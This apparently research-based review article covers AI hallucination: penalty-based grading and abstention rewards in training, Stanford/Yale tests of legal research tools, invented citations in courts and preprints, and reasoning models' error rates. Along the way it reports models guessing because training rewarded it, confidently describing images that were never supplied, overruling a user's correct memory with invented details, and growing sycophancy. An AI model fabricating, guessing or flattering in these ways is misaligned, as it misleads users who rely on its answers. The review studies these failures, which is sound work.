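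These results depend on what counts as a fact. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the framework Kalai and Vempala published in 2024, on which the later work builds, has no notion of truth. In that framework, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that is not in Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 version separates valid statements from errors but assumes that the training text contains no errors. Real training text contains many, so Kalai and colleagues expect the actual rates to be higher.

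### What a wrong answer should cost

Post-training is meant to change habits like these, so the theorem can't explain why models still hallucinate afterward. Kalai and colleagues blame grading, since most benchmarks give no credit for abstaining, while even an unlikely guess can earn a point.

Their remedy is to make errors expensive. The examiner picks a confidence threshold *t* and deducts *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, a guess then earns, on average,

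*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

points, which is more than zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* at 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. (The 2025 preprint gives it as 2, but that is a misprint.) A model that is 60% sure of its answer can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points and should abstain. At 90% it can expect 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = +0.6 points and should answer. A threshold of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9, the figure that SimpleQA's creators had suggested.

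The American SAT once had penalties of this kind, and Indian entrance exams such as the JEE have used them too. Kalai and colleagues add that examiners should state the penalty in the question itself, so that a model can adjust to it as a student would. They also want this done on the main benchmarks, since a separate hallucination test has little influence when hundreds of others reward guessing.

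### The same questions under two rules

In the version of their work published in Nature in April 2026, Kalai and colleagues ran a comparison much like OpenAI's earlier one, testing o4-mini and a small GPT-5 model on SimpleQA. They added a second round in which they told both models never to abstain.

| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
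| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Never abstain | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Never abstain | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

With the instruction, the two models performed almost identically. GPT-5-mini had learned hardly any more of the facts than its predecessor, and its low error rate in the first round came from abstaining.

GPT-5-mini also abstained on the right questions. When told to guess, it answered questions it had previously abstained on, about 62% of the total, but its accuracy rose by only about 6 percentage points, so only about one in ten of these guesses was right. This supports Habib's claim that the knowledge is "kind of there". Even so, more than half of the answers it gave in the first round were wrong, so it should have abstained much more often.

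Larger models had the same weakness. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues gave SimpleQA to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 and stated the scoring rule in each question. All four abstained more as the penalty for errors rose. With a penalty of 1 point per error, stating the rule raised GPT-5's average score per question from 0.05 to 0.18, and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, however, all four models scored below zero, which is worse than they would have scored by answering "I don't know" to every question.

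### Objections to the grading argument

In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) reject the idea that better grading could fix hallucination. They argue that a language model works with statistical patterns rather than facts, and that its falsehoods come from how it fundamentally works.

*Incentives or Ontology?* correctly argues that no benchmark can give a model a way to check its sentences against the world. But changing a single instruction raised GPT-5-mini's wrong answers from 21% to 77% of questions, with no change to its architecture. Most of its potential errors therefore depended on whether it answered or abstained. The paper is more persuasive about the errors that remained after four leading models were given the scoring rule.

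Kalai and colleagues have less support for their claim that leaderboards cause the guessing. They show that most benchmarks reward it, but not that developers trained models to guess for that reason. OpenAI released a model that abstained on half of SimpleQA while the leaderboards still favored guessing, so developers could evidently resist the pressure. Horokh and Rizzo mention that Anthropic used a net score in 2026, adding one point for each right answer and deducting one for each wrong one. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* puts more of the blame on competition in general. It argues that companies neglected hallucination because they cared more about beating their rivals, and that the simplicity of the findings is a sign of how little money had gone into the question.

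Choosing a penalty is also a practical problem. Horokh and Rizzo give the example of a wrong birthday, which does little harm in casual conversation but could do a lot if a hospital needs the date to confirm the right treatment. Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before it answers. Their three categories of right, wrong and abstained also fit a one-line answer better than a biography with thirty claims, some of them hedged.

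### Training models to abstain

Developers can apply the same idea in training without waiting for benchmarks to change. In a common form of reinforcement learning, a model attempts each question several times, a program scores the attempts against an answer key, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Usually, only correct answers earn a reward.

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) changed the scores to +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. When one attempt at a question abstains and another invents an answer, the usual scoring counts both as equal failures, so the model learns nothing from the difference. With three scores, the abstention scores higher and becomes more likely. If most of the attempts are right, abstaining scores below average and becomes less likely, so training still favors answering the questions the model can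 get right.

They compared this reward with other kinds of training on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. The table gives averages over four sets of questions, which the model answered without retrieval. The model abstained on the questions it got neither right nor wrong.

| Further training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Human feedback (RLHF) | 20.7% | 57.8% | 21.5% |
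| Reward for right answers only | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Three scores (TruthRL) | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

Rewarding only right answers raised accuracy but made the model stop abstaining, as Kalai and colleagues would predict. The three-score reward cut wrong answers by more than half but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. When the model also had retrieved documents, its accuracy rose as well.

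The RLHF row is a small test of Sutskever's proposal, and the result went against it, since wrong answers increased and right answers fell by a third. But the test covered only one small model, and the effect varied. On one of the four question sets, RLHF reduced wrong answers from 44.5% to 35.3%. A large developer with better raters might also have done better. Still, changing what earned a reward worked far better here than human feedback did.

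Other teams got similar results with other methods. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a reward based on checking a model's answers against retrieved documents. After this training, the small model Qwen3-8B abstained on 55% of the factual questions in PopQA. It would otherwise have answered most of these wrongly, and its accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that developers can set the balance between accuracy and errors by adjusting the reward for "I don't know". Moderate rewards reduced errors without much loss of accuracy, especially in larger models.

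The method closest to Habib's idea came from MIT in July 2025, three months after his one-year deadline passed. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) has the model give both an answer and a numerical confidence, and rewards it based on both. A right answer earns one point. Training then deducts the square of the gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence loses 0.81 points, while one given with 10% confidence loses 0.01. For any given answer, the model does best on average by stating its true chance of being right. This method kept accuracy high and improved calibration, which ordinary reinforcement learning made worse. In October 2026, *RL-ARC* (2026) extended the approach to the confidence a model expresses while it reasons.

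A model with well-calibrated confidence can still invent things, however. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could give only false answers, attach 0% confidence to each, and be perfectly calibrated. Someone still has to withhold the low-confidence answers, because many users will ignore the warning.

Rewarding abstention can also make training collapse. *KARL* (2026) describes how this can happen when correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions each get a fixed score. Early in training, many questions produce only wrong answers and abstentions, so abstaining repeatedly gets the higher score. Eventually the model answers "I don't know" on every attempt at a question, and because all the attempts get the same score, it has nothing left to learn from. *KARL* proposes a reward that adjusts during training to what the model can and cannot answer.

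*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) explains this collapse mathematically and presents it as a caveat to Kalai and colleagues' program. A penalty may make abstention the best policy in theory without teaching the model to abstain. The paper suggests a fix similar to the MIT method, provided that correctness carries more weight than calibration. Otherwise, a model could score higher by giving an answer it was certain was wrong, with a stated confidence of 0%, than by making an honest attempt with a small chance of success.

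### What Habib got wrong

Sutskever's forecast failed as he stated it. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 about two years after his interview, and it still hardly ever abstained. Reinforcement learning can teach models to abstain, but the successful versions depended on checking answers and scoring "I don't know" above a false answer. These methods count as his "other variant" only on a generous reading, and none has addressed hallucination "completely".

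Habib's one-year deadline passed in April 2025, the month OpenAI released the error-prone o4-mini. Its more cautious successor came four months later. If he was predicting that the chatbots people used would stop hallucinating, he was clearly wrong.

His error was mostly about what developers would choose to do. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which abstained often, came out two months after he spoke. The later training methods also drew on old ideas. The rule for scoring confidence in the MIT work dates from 1950, and exams had penalized wrong answers for decades. Researchers made both work on language models within months of his deadline. If a large developer had prioritized abstention in April 2024, it could probably have released a model with far fewer invented facts by April 2025, though the model would have answered somewhat fewer questions correctly and frustrated some users.

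But "solve" implies more than a large reduction, and he was also too optimistic about whether that was feasible. The leading models of early 2026 still guessed too often, even when the question included the penalty for a wrong answer. Most of the successful training experiments used small models and short questions with known answers, which are much easier to score than a long report.

On the same panel, Habib gave a reason why developers might not hurry to solve hallucination. He said models could be useful without a solution because people were used to fault-tolerant products, such as a search engine that returns a list of links instead of an answer. He also wanted some hallucination to remain so that models could act as "conjecture machines" and propose "weird and novel" ideas, as long as something filtered them afterwards.

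## Legal research tools sold as hallucination-free

Sutskever and Habib both wanted to change how developers train a model. Retrieval instead gives a model documents to answer from, without retraining it. By late 2023, companies were selling retrieval tools to lawyers as a working solution to hallucination. Because their claims were about existing products, anyone with access could check them immediately.

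Lawyers had good reason to want a research tool that did not hallucinate. In 2023 a New York lawyer faced sanctions for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented, and Chief Justice John Roberts mentioned hallucinations in his annual report as a barrier to using AI in legal practice. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) collected companies' assurances about their tools. Casetext, a legal technology company, wrote in 2023 that its assistant "does not make up facts, or 'hallucinate,'" because it answered from reliable sources or not at all. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw and bought Casetext for $650 million, wrote, "We avoid [hallucinations] by relying on the trusted content within Westlaw". In February 2024 a Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero". LexisNexis, Westlaw's main competitor,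 promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations".

According to Magesh and colleagues, a team from Stanford and Yale, none of these companies had published clear evidence for its claims. The team tested the products itself.

### How retrieval works and where it fails

A typical retrieval system converts each document into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts about similar things get similar numbers. When a user asks a question, the system converts the question the same way and finds the documents with the closest numbers. It adds passages from those documents to the prompt, which the language model uses to write its answer.

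The effect is like an open-book exam. If a user asks when the US Supreme Court decided *Brown v. Board of Education*, the model can take the year from the case record instead of relying on what it learned in training.

Models can be very unreliable when they cite academic work without retrieving documents. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) had four models write short academic paragraphs with references and no retrieval, then looked up all 17,443 references in two scholarly databases. Under the most favorable instructions, they could confirm that 47.5% of the best model's references existed. When they asked for only recent publications, the confirmed share for GPT-4o fell from 23.5% to 1.9%, even though almost all of its references had dates in the requested range. Some of the unconfirmed references were real, but when people checked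 a sample of the uncertain ones, nearly half were fabricated.

Retrieval should help a great deal here, but it can fail in several ways, including by finding the wrong document. Magesh and colleagues asked LexisNexis's assistant, Lexis+ AI, about notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge. It named *Luther v. Locke*, a real 2010 case, probably because the plaintiff was called William Luther and the word "judge" appears nine times in the short opinion. This kind of search can always find a closest match, even when the library contains no answer.

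The model can also misread a document. The assistant's summary of *Luther v. Locke* mentioned an appeal against a decision by a Judge Ellis, which is hard to reconcile with an opinion by Judge Wilgarten. Judge Brinkema wrote the opinion. The case was not notable either, since only one court document outside the case's own history had cited it.

A legal document can closely match a question and still mislead. When the researchers asked about abortion law in a trial run, Lexis+ AI applied the "undue burden" standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. The answer linked to a different case, which was real and still valid but described *Casey* as it stood before it was overruled. A lawyer who checked only that the linked case existed and was still good law would have missed the error.

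A model can also cite the right source for a claim that the source doesn't make. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) gives an example involving SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions described earlier. A model cited the real SimpleQA paper for the claim that the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge", but that paper describes choosing questions whose answers would not change.

### The test of the legal products

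Magesh and colleagues wrote or adapted 202 legal questions and registered them publicly before testing the products, so they couldn't later drop questions the products had answered well. Eighty were general research questions, including some from practice bar exams. Seventy concerned law that varies between courts or had recently changed. Another 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false assumption that the product should correct. The researchers typed the questions into each product and reviewed the answers themselves.

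The researchers counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained any false information or cited a source that did not support its claims. For example, "The Constitution protects same-sex marriage" is accurate if the answer cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the 2015 case that established the right. The same sentence is a hallucination if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, and incomplete if it cites nothing. The researchers also classified refusals as incomplete.

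The researchers tested Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. The products hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions. Figures marked "about" in the table are derived from results in the researchers' text.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | about 18% | about 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | about 25% | 33% |
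| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | over 60% | about 17% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI look equally reliable in the last column, but Ask Practical Law AI gave far fewer complete answers. Excluding incomplete answers, about 21% of Lexis+ AI's answers were hallucinated, compared with 44% for Westlaw and over 40% for Ask Practical Law AI.

The researchers also tested GPT-4 on the same questions without any documents, and it hallucinated more often than the legal products did. The comparison with Westlaw is the most informative because its assistant appears to run on GPT-4. Retrieval therefore reduced hallucination, as the companies had said, but Westlaw's assistant still hallucinated in one answer in three, far more than "nearly zero".

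These percentages are per answer, so the share of false statements must have been lower. Some questions were also harder than average, since lawyers rarely ask questions that rest on a false assumption. But the researchers wrote the questions without knowing which ones the products would get wrong, so they did not select for failures as SimpleQA's creators had.

### What the vendors meant by hallucination

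LexisNexis's promise covered "linked legal citations", and in a narrow sense the company may have kept it for most answers. A citation that links to a real document is not invented, even if the answer misdescribes the document. Magesh and colleagues object that by this standard a product could link to *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question and still be hallucination-free. They also mention a report that Lexis+ AI cited cases from 2025 before that year had begun, which would break even the narrow promise.

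Thomson Reuters executives used the word "hallucination" inconsistently. One seemed to apply it only to cases, statutes or regulations that don't exist, while another defined hallucinations as "responses that sound plausible but are completely false".

The narrow definition leaves out the errors that are harder to catch. A lawyer can find out in seconds that a case doesn't exist, but has to read a real case to learn that it doesn't support the argument. One law firm that tried such products found it difficult to measure whether they saved any time, because it had to check their answers.

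LexisNexis released a second version of its product after the researchers finished testing in April 2024, so their results do not cover it. The company said at the time that "our promise is not perfection", and repeated that its linked citations were hallucination-free. That promise is reasonable, but a lawyer who had read the advertisement a few months earlier would probably have expected more.

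Thomson Reuters had a different ground for complaint, because the first release of the study covered Ask Practical Law AI but not AI-Assisted Research, the company's product for searching cases and statutes. Ask Practical Law AI draws on about 90,000 guides and other resources that lawyers wrote for the company, so it was poorly suited to questions such as who wrote a particular opinion. However, Thomson Reuters marketed that library for general legal research. It also refused the researchers' three requests for access to AI-Assisted Research, then granted access after the first results came out.

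The researchers added AI-Assisted Research to the study in June 2024. It gave accurate answers about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI, which confirmed the objection that the first release, by testing only the smaller product, had made Thomson Reuters look less helpful than it was. But AI-Assisted Research also hallucinated about twice as often, which weakened the company's claim about hallucination.

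### Web search in 2026

By 2026 ordinary chatbots could search the web, which gave them access to far more material than any legal database. On easy questions, web search nearly solves the problem. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, gets 95.1% of SimpleQA right with web search, close to the test's practical ceiling of about 97%.

Longer answers on well-documented subjects show a similar gain. The FActScore test breaks biographies into single statements and checks each one. GPT-5-thinking's false statements on that test make up 3.7% of the total in OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and 1.0% in its *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*.

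*HalluHard* tests harder material, with 950 opening questions on law, medicine, scientific research and coding. Most of its legal questions come from Magesh and colleagues' study, so it is the closest thing to a repeat of that study on newer models, although it tests general-purpose models rather than the vendors' products. After each of the first two answers, another model plays the user and asks a follow-up question. Outside coding, the tested model has to cite a source for every factual claim.

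A separate AI system then takes up to five claims from each answer, finds the cited sources and reads them in full where it can. It marks a claim as hallucinated if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support the claim. In a check of about 120 claims, it agreed with human readers 88% of the time on whether the sources supported them, while two human readers agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. Some of the hallucinations it reports are therefore probably its own mistakes. For coding, it marks the whole answer as hallucinated if it finds a software package or function that doesn't exist.

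Fan and colleagues tested two leading models of the time, both with and without web search. The table gives the share of checked claims that were hallucinated, except for coding, where it gives the share of all answers that were hallucinated.

| Subject | GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | With search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
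| Research | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medicine | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Coding | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Web search lowered the average hallucination rate for both models, and halved it for Claude. It raised the rate in two of the eight comparisons, for GPT-5.2-thinking on law and Claude on coding. Those increases were two and three percentage points, small enough to be chance given the number of claims and answers checked. Quoting only those two results could make it seem that search causes hallucination, when overall it clearly reduces it.

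The 33% for Claude on law matches Westlaw's 33% in the earlier study, but Claude's figure is a share of claims, while Westlaw's is a share of answers. If each claim in a five-claim answer had an independent 33% chance of failing, about 86% of the answers would contain at least one failure. This doesn't mean Claude is worse than the 2024 Westlaw product, because *HalluHard* requires a source for every claim and counts a true claim as a failure if the source doesn't support it.

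On research questions, search removed most faulty references but left many claims that their sources didn't support. The share of claims with a faulty reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2-thinking. The share of claims that their sources didn't support fell from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2-thinking and was 29.5% for Claude with search.

Fan and colleagues give a partial explanation. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results, so the models often had to cite papers they had not read. GPT-5.2-thinking cited more research papers, while Claude cited more encyclopedia-style pages, which it could read. A scientist might prefer citations to research papers despite the higher error rate, because the papers are the original sources. The finding also suggests that letting models open PDFs would be a fairly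 simple way to fix some of the remaining errors.

On subjects where models had to cite sources, hallucination rates also rose as the conversation went on, partly because models repeated their earlier mistakes. Depending on the model and subject, between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer came up again later. In coding the rate fell, probably because the follow-up questions became narrower.

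The belief that retrieval would solve hallucination was therefore largely right about invented sources but wrong about the misuse of real ones, which LexisNexis's promise had not covered.

### Invented citations in courts and journals

Voss (2026) reports in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* that by June 2026 a public tracker had identified 1,598 US court cases involving citations fabricated by AI, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. In one case, a court ordered more than $110,000 in sanctions against lawyers who had cited 15 nonexistent cases and eight invented quotations.

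The eightfold rise in a year may partly reflect better detection and reporting, because judges and opposing lawyers have learned to look for invented citations, and a tracker receives more reports as it becomes well known. The count is also a poor test of legal research products. A product linked to a real database can prevent citations to nonexistent cases more easily than other errors, so most of these citations probably came from general chatbots.

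Scientific papers allow a more systematic count, because a computer can look up every reference. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, most of them preprints, which are posted online before peer review. The researchers searched for each title in two large databases and then, if necessary, on Google Scholar. Even in papers from before ChatGPT, they could not find a small share of titles because of typing errors or gaps in the databases. They counted only the increase above this baseline as invented.

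By August 2025, invented references made up 0.39% of all references on arXiv, a preprint server used mainly in physics, mathematics and computer science. The share was 0.27% in a sample of journal articles from PubMed Central, a biomedical archive, and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts working papers in the social sciences, law and the humanities. The estimate for all of 2025 was 146,932 invented references across four archives, assuming the trend continued after the data ended in August.

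AI is the most likely cause of the increase after 2022 in titles that can't be found, though something else could have caused it. The rate was higher in fields where more abstracts showed signs of AI-assisted writing, and in the individual papers that showed such signs. The estimate leaves out real papers cited for claims that don't appear in them. Judging by *HalluHard*, those could easily outnumber the invented ones.

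The invented references were spread thinly over many papers, which suggests that ordinary researchers were accepting some of a model's suggestions without checking them. The number rose fastest from mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT appeared. Zhao, Wang and colleagues think this may be because AI search and research assistants had begun to supply references automatically. If so, the number of invented references grew fastest while retrieval was making each reference more reliable.

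That is possible because the number of errors depends on how much people use a tool as well as how often it goes wrong. Suppose lawyers take 100,000 citations from chatbots in one year and 5% of them, or 5,000, are invented. If the rate falls to 0.5% a few years later but lawyers take two million citations, 10,000 will be invented.

Web search cut Claude's faulty references on *HalluHard*'s research questions by a factor of about 5.5, but the total number of faulty references would still rise if people asked for six times as many references. Counts of invented references from courts and journals can therefore keep growing even though newer models rarely invent any when asked for a literature review.

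The number of invented citations that reach a court also depends on how carefully people check. If the lawyers in the example caught 90% of them in the first year, 500 would reach a court. If they came to trust the later tool, which was ten times as accurate, and caught only 80%, 2,000 would reach a court, four times as many.

Moderators and peer reviewers miss most of the invented references that careless authors submit. Zhao, Wang and colleagues estimate that 79% of the invented references in papers submitted to arXiv pass its moderators, who do not routinely check reference lists. The researchers also followed 2,241 biology preprints with untraceable references through to journal publication, and found that 85% of the references they judged to be invented remained in the published versions.

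## Reasoning models and elementary errors

While legal publishers were selling retrieval, OpenAI was developing reasoning models. It released a preview of its first, o1, in September 2024. The hope was that working through intermediate steps would stop models from making elementary mistakes, such as miscounting letters, and from inventing facts.

### What people expected of o1

PC Gamer's *Look out, OpenAI's latest chatbot hallucinates less* raised hopes of both fewer hallucinations and fewer elementary errors, with a headline adding that the chatbot "might even count to three". OpenAI's own claims were more modest. Jerry Tworek, its research lead, said that "this model hallucinates less" but that "we can't say we solved hallucinations", according to Futurism's *A Copy Editor's Worst Nightmare*. Altman called o1 "still flawed, still limited".

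Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI earlier that year, went further in a December 2024 talk at NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. The Star's *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says* (2024) reports that he expected pre-training to end as the main source of progress, "because we have but one internet". As one alternative, he suggested having a model evaluate several answers before settling on the best, which should make it more accurate. CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on superintelligence* quotes him saying that future systems "will not get confused". He added, "I'm not saying how by the way, and I'm not saying when".

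In 2023 he had mentioned two years. The later forecast can't be scored, because it has no date and it is unclear whether "confused" covers invented facts. The idea behind it is that a model that works through a problem before answering should make fewer mistakes of every kind, and that is easier to test.

Early results on elementary errors were good. Digital Trends noted that o1 could answer "which is bigger, 9.11 or 9.9?", which earlier models had gotten wrong. The model also solved 83% of the problems in a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 13% for GPT-4o.

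The evidence on invented facts was mixed. OpenAI tested o1 on PersonQA, a set of questions about people that can be answered from public information. The model's hallucination rate was 20%, compared with 30% for GPT-4o. But according to Euronews (2024), people who tried the model for OpenAI reported that it tended to hallucinate more than GPT-4o and was less likely to admit it had no answer. Both findings could be right, because testers choose their own subjects, and OpenAI warned that its evaluations left out whole fields such as chemistry.

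### Why intermediate steps help with letters and sums

Before reasoning models, chatbots often answered that "strawberry" contains two Rs. As with the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", they made this mistake because they received text in chunks, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", instead of letters. But the same models could spell the word correctly, as the newsletter Pascal's Chatbot Q&As points out, so they had the information they needed to count the Rs.

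A model that answers immediately has to combine what it has learned about the spelling of each of those chunks and add up the Rs, all while computing a single token. A reasoning model can first write the word out with a running count: s, t, r (1), a, w, b, e, r (2), r (3), y. Each letter then appears separately in the text, and each step depends only on the next letter and the latest count.

Working in steps also helps with arithmetic. Take 27 + 15 in base 8, where the digits run from 0 to 7. The training text must contain "27 + 15 = 42" many times, because that is the answer in base 10, and a model that answers at once may repeat it. A model that works in steps adds 7 and 5 to get twelve, which is one eight and four left over. It writes down 4 and carries 1, then adds 2, 1 and the carried 1 to get 4, so the answer is 44. Comparing 9.11 and 9.9 takes only one intermediate step, because the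 comparison is easy once the model has rewritten 9.9 as 9.90.

Unlike questions about obscure facts, these problems contain everything a model needs to solve them, apart from general rules it learned in training. For example, one SimpleQA question is who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. If a model learned nothing in training that connects the winner, Michio Sugeno, with the award, it can still reason that the winner was probably a senior researcher in neural networks or a related field and list people who fit. But this only makes the guess more plausible, and a plausible wrong name is harder for a user to catch than a silly one.

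Reasoning can still help with facts indirectly. A model may recall a name after writing down related details, or rule out a candidate who died before the event in question. Reasoning may also show that all the candidates are guesses, which is a good reason to abstain, but whether the model does so depends on what its training rewarded. On SimpleQA, o1 answered more questions correctly than GPT-4o and abstained more often. This is consistent with reasoning helping, though it may not account for all of the difference.

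### o3 and o4-mini on PersonQA

On 16 April 2025, OpenAI released two reasoning models, o3 and the smaller o4-mini. Their system card (OpenAI, 2025), which reports their safety tests, put the hallucination rate on PersonQA at 33% for o3, about twice o1's 16%, and at 48% for o4-mini.

The table combines these results with those in the earlier system card for o1. OpenAI doesn't state the denominator of the hallucination rate, but on SimpleQA its accuracy and hallucination figures for o3 add up to 100%, so the rate appears to be a share of all questions. The last two columns are valid only if this is also true of PersonQA.

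| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 30% | 20% | 38% |
| o1, at launch | 55% | 20% | 25% | 27% |
| o1, retested in 2025 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 25% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 36% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 57% |

OpenAI explained that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", and so makes more accurate claims as well as more inaccurate ones. The figures fit this. Compared with the retested o1, o3 answered about 29 more questions in every hundred, getting 12 more right and 17 more wrong. A user who wanted as many correct answers as possible would have preferred o3. But if a right answer adds a point and a wrong answer subtracts one, o1 scores 31 and o3 scores 26.

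o3's answers were also less reliable, so the fact that it made more claims doesn't fully explain its errors. About 36% of its answers were wrong, compared with 25% for o1. o3's error rate was close to that of GPT-4o, which had no reasoning training, so on this test o3 lost most of the reliability that o1 had gained.

The doubling also depends on which version of o1 is the baseline. OpenAI used the latest version, which abstained more often than the launch version. Compared with the launch version, the hallucination rate rose by about two-thirds, from 20% to 33%.

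OpenAI had a simpler explanation for o4-mini. It said that smaller models have less knowledge of the world and hallucinate more. On SimpleQA, o4-mini answered 79% of the questions incorrectly. Making more claims had a smaller effect for o3 on that test. It answered 51% of the questions incorrectly, compared with 44% for o1, and 49% correctly, compared with 47% for o1.

OpenAI wrote that it needed more research to understand the cause. One likely cause is the reward used in training. OpenAI trained these models with large-scale reinforcement learning, and if it mostly rewarded correct answers, guessing would have earned more reward than abstaining. The small Meta model described earlier stopped abstaining altogether when trained with that kind of reward. The system card doesn't describe the rewards for o3, so this explanation is a guess.

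*AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) describes an OpenAI test in which testers deleted the image that a question was about, and o3 answered anyway 86.7% of the time. Missing knowledge can't explain this failure, because the model only had to reply that there was no image.

Reasoning didn't make the rise unavoidable. GPT-5-mini, a later reasoning model, gave far fewer wrong answers on SimpleQA than o4-mini, almost entirely because it abstained more often.

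Letting a model reason longer before it answers doesn't reliably help either. In July 2026 the blogger shubhamg, in *It's Not a Lie If You Believe It*, asked Claude Opus 4.8 about an episode of the sitcom *Seinfeld*. Even at maximum thinking effort, the model told a user who remembered the plot correctly that they were wrong. It attributed the story to a different character, apparently because it seemed like something he would do, and invented a girlfriend named Gwen. The blogger sent about 2,250 queries, but a test of one sitcom plot can't establish a general error rate, and the grading software also fabricated results about ten times. The example does show that a model can reason at length from a false memory and still conclude that the memory is correct.

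### Fifty findings, tested again

The broadest evidence on how both kinds of fault have changed comes from *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026), a Stanford study published on 2 November. Queen and Zou took 50 widely cited findings about language models and repeated the tests on 20 newer models. Eight developers released these models between July 2024 and September 2026. The models ranged from small to large, and some had openly available weights.

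For each finding, Queen and Zou calculated how strong the effect was in each model relative to the original paper. A value of 1 means the effect is as strong as in the original paper, and 0 means it has disappeared. They then fitted a trend line across the models by release date and read off its value at 30 September 2026. If that value was 0.2 or less, they classified the finding as expired.

One of the findings came from Walters and Wilder, who asked ChatGPT in 2023 to write short literature reviews and then tried to find every work it cited. ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 at the time, and 55% of its citations were fake. This finding would count as expired if the trend line had fallen to a fifth of that rate, or 11%, although a literature review with one fake reference in nine would still be unusable. The newest models did much better than the 11% threshold. Queen and Zou report that GPT-6.1 Sol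 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented citations, although some other models still did. Turner's 2026 commentary, *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, describes the leading models' rate of fake citations as at or approaching zero.

| Verdict | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) | Miscounting letters, arithmetic in other bases, invented citations, giving up correct answers when a user objects |
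| Weakened | 17 (34%) | Hallucination on niche subjects, invented names of software packages, failure to follow instructions over several turns |
| Persists | 8 (16%) | Mostly preferences and judgments |
| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | Favoring one's own writing when judging, praise that follows the user's preference, uneven "random" numbers |

Five of the nine findings about reasoning had expired. Most of the 22 findings that had expired overall were about failures at tasks that newer models can do, such as counting letters, which o1 was supposed to get right.

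Errors of knowledge lasted longer. Hallucination on niche subjects lessened but did not disappear, and so did the "reversal curse", in which a model that can name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, may be unable to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Models also still had some trouble with two-hop questions, which combine two facts, such as naming the capital of the country where a given writer was born.

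Invented citations are the exception, since they are errors of knowledge and yet they went away. This may be partly because a model writing a literature review can choose what to cite, and can keep to famous papers that appear in thousands of reference lists. When someone asks about a niche subject, the model doesn't have that choice and must recall the fact, look it up or abstain. Asking for only recent publications narrows the model's choice, and it made GPT-4o's references far less reliable in the citation experiment described earlier. A newer model would presumably do better, but the same restriction would probably make its task harder too.

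Queen and Zou conclude that most of the findings had expired or lost much of their strength within 15 months of publication. In *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* ("AI models no longer invent references, but flatter more and more"), an article for the Russian magazine TechInsider, Gubailovsky reports that the original findings date from late 2022 to late 2025, and that those that expired took about 16 months on average. The quickest to expire was a tendency to reason for too long about simple arithmetic, which newer models stopped doing within a month and a half. A stereotype of Black women as "resilient" lasted more than three years.

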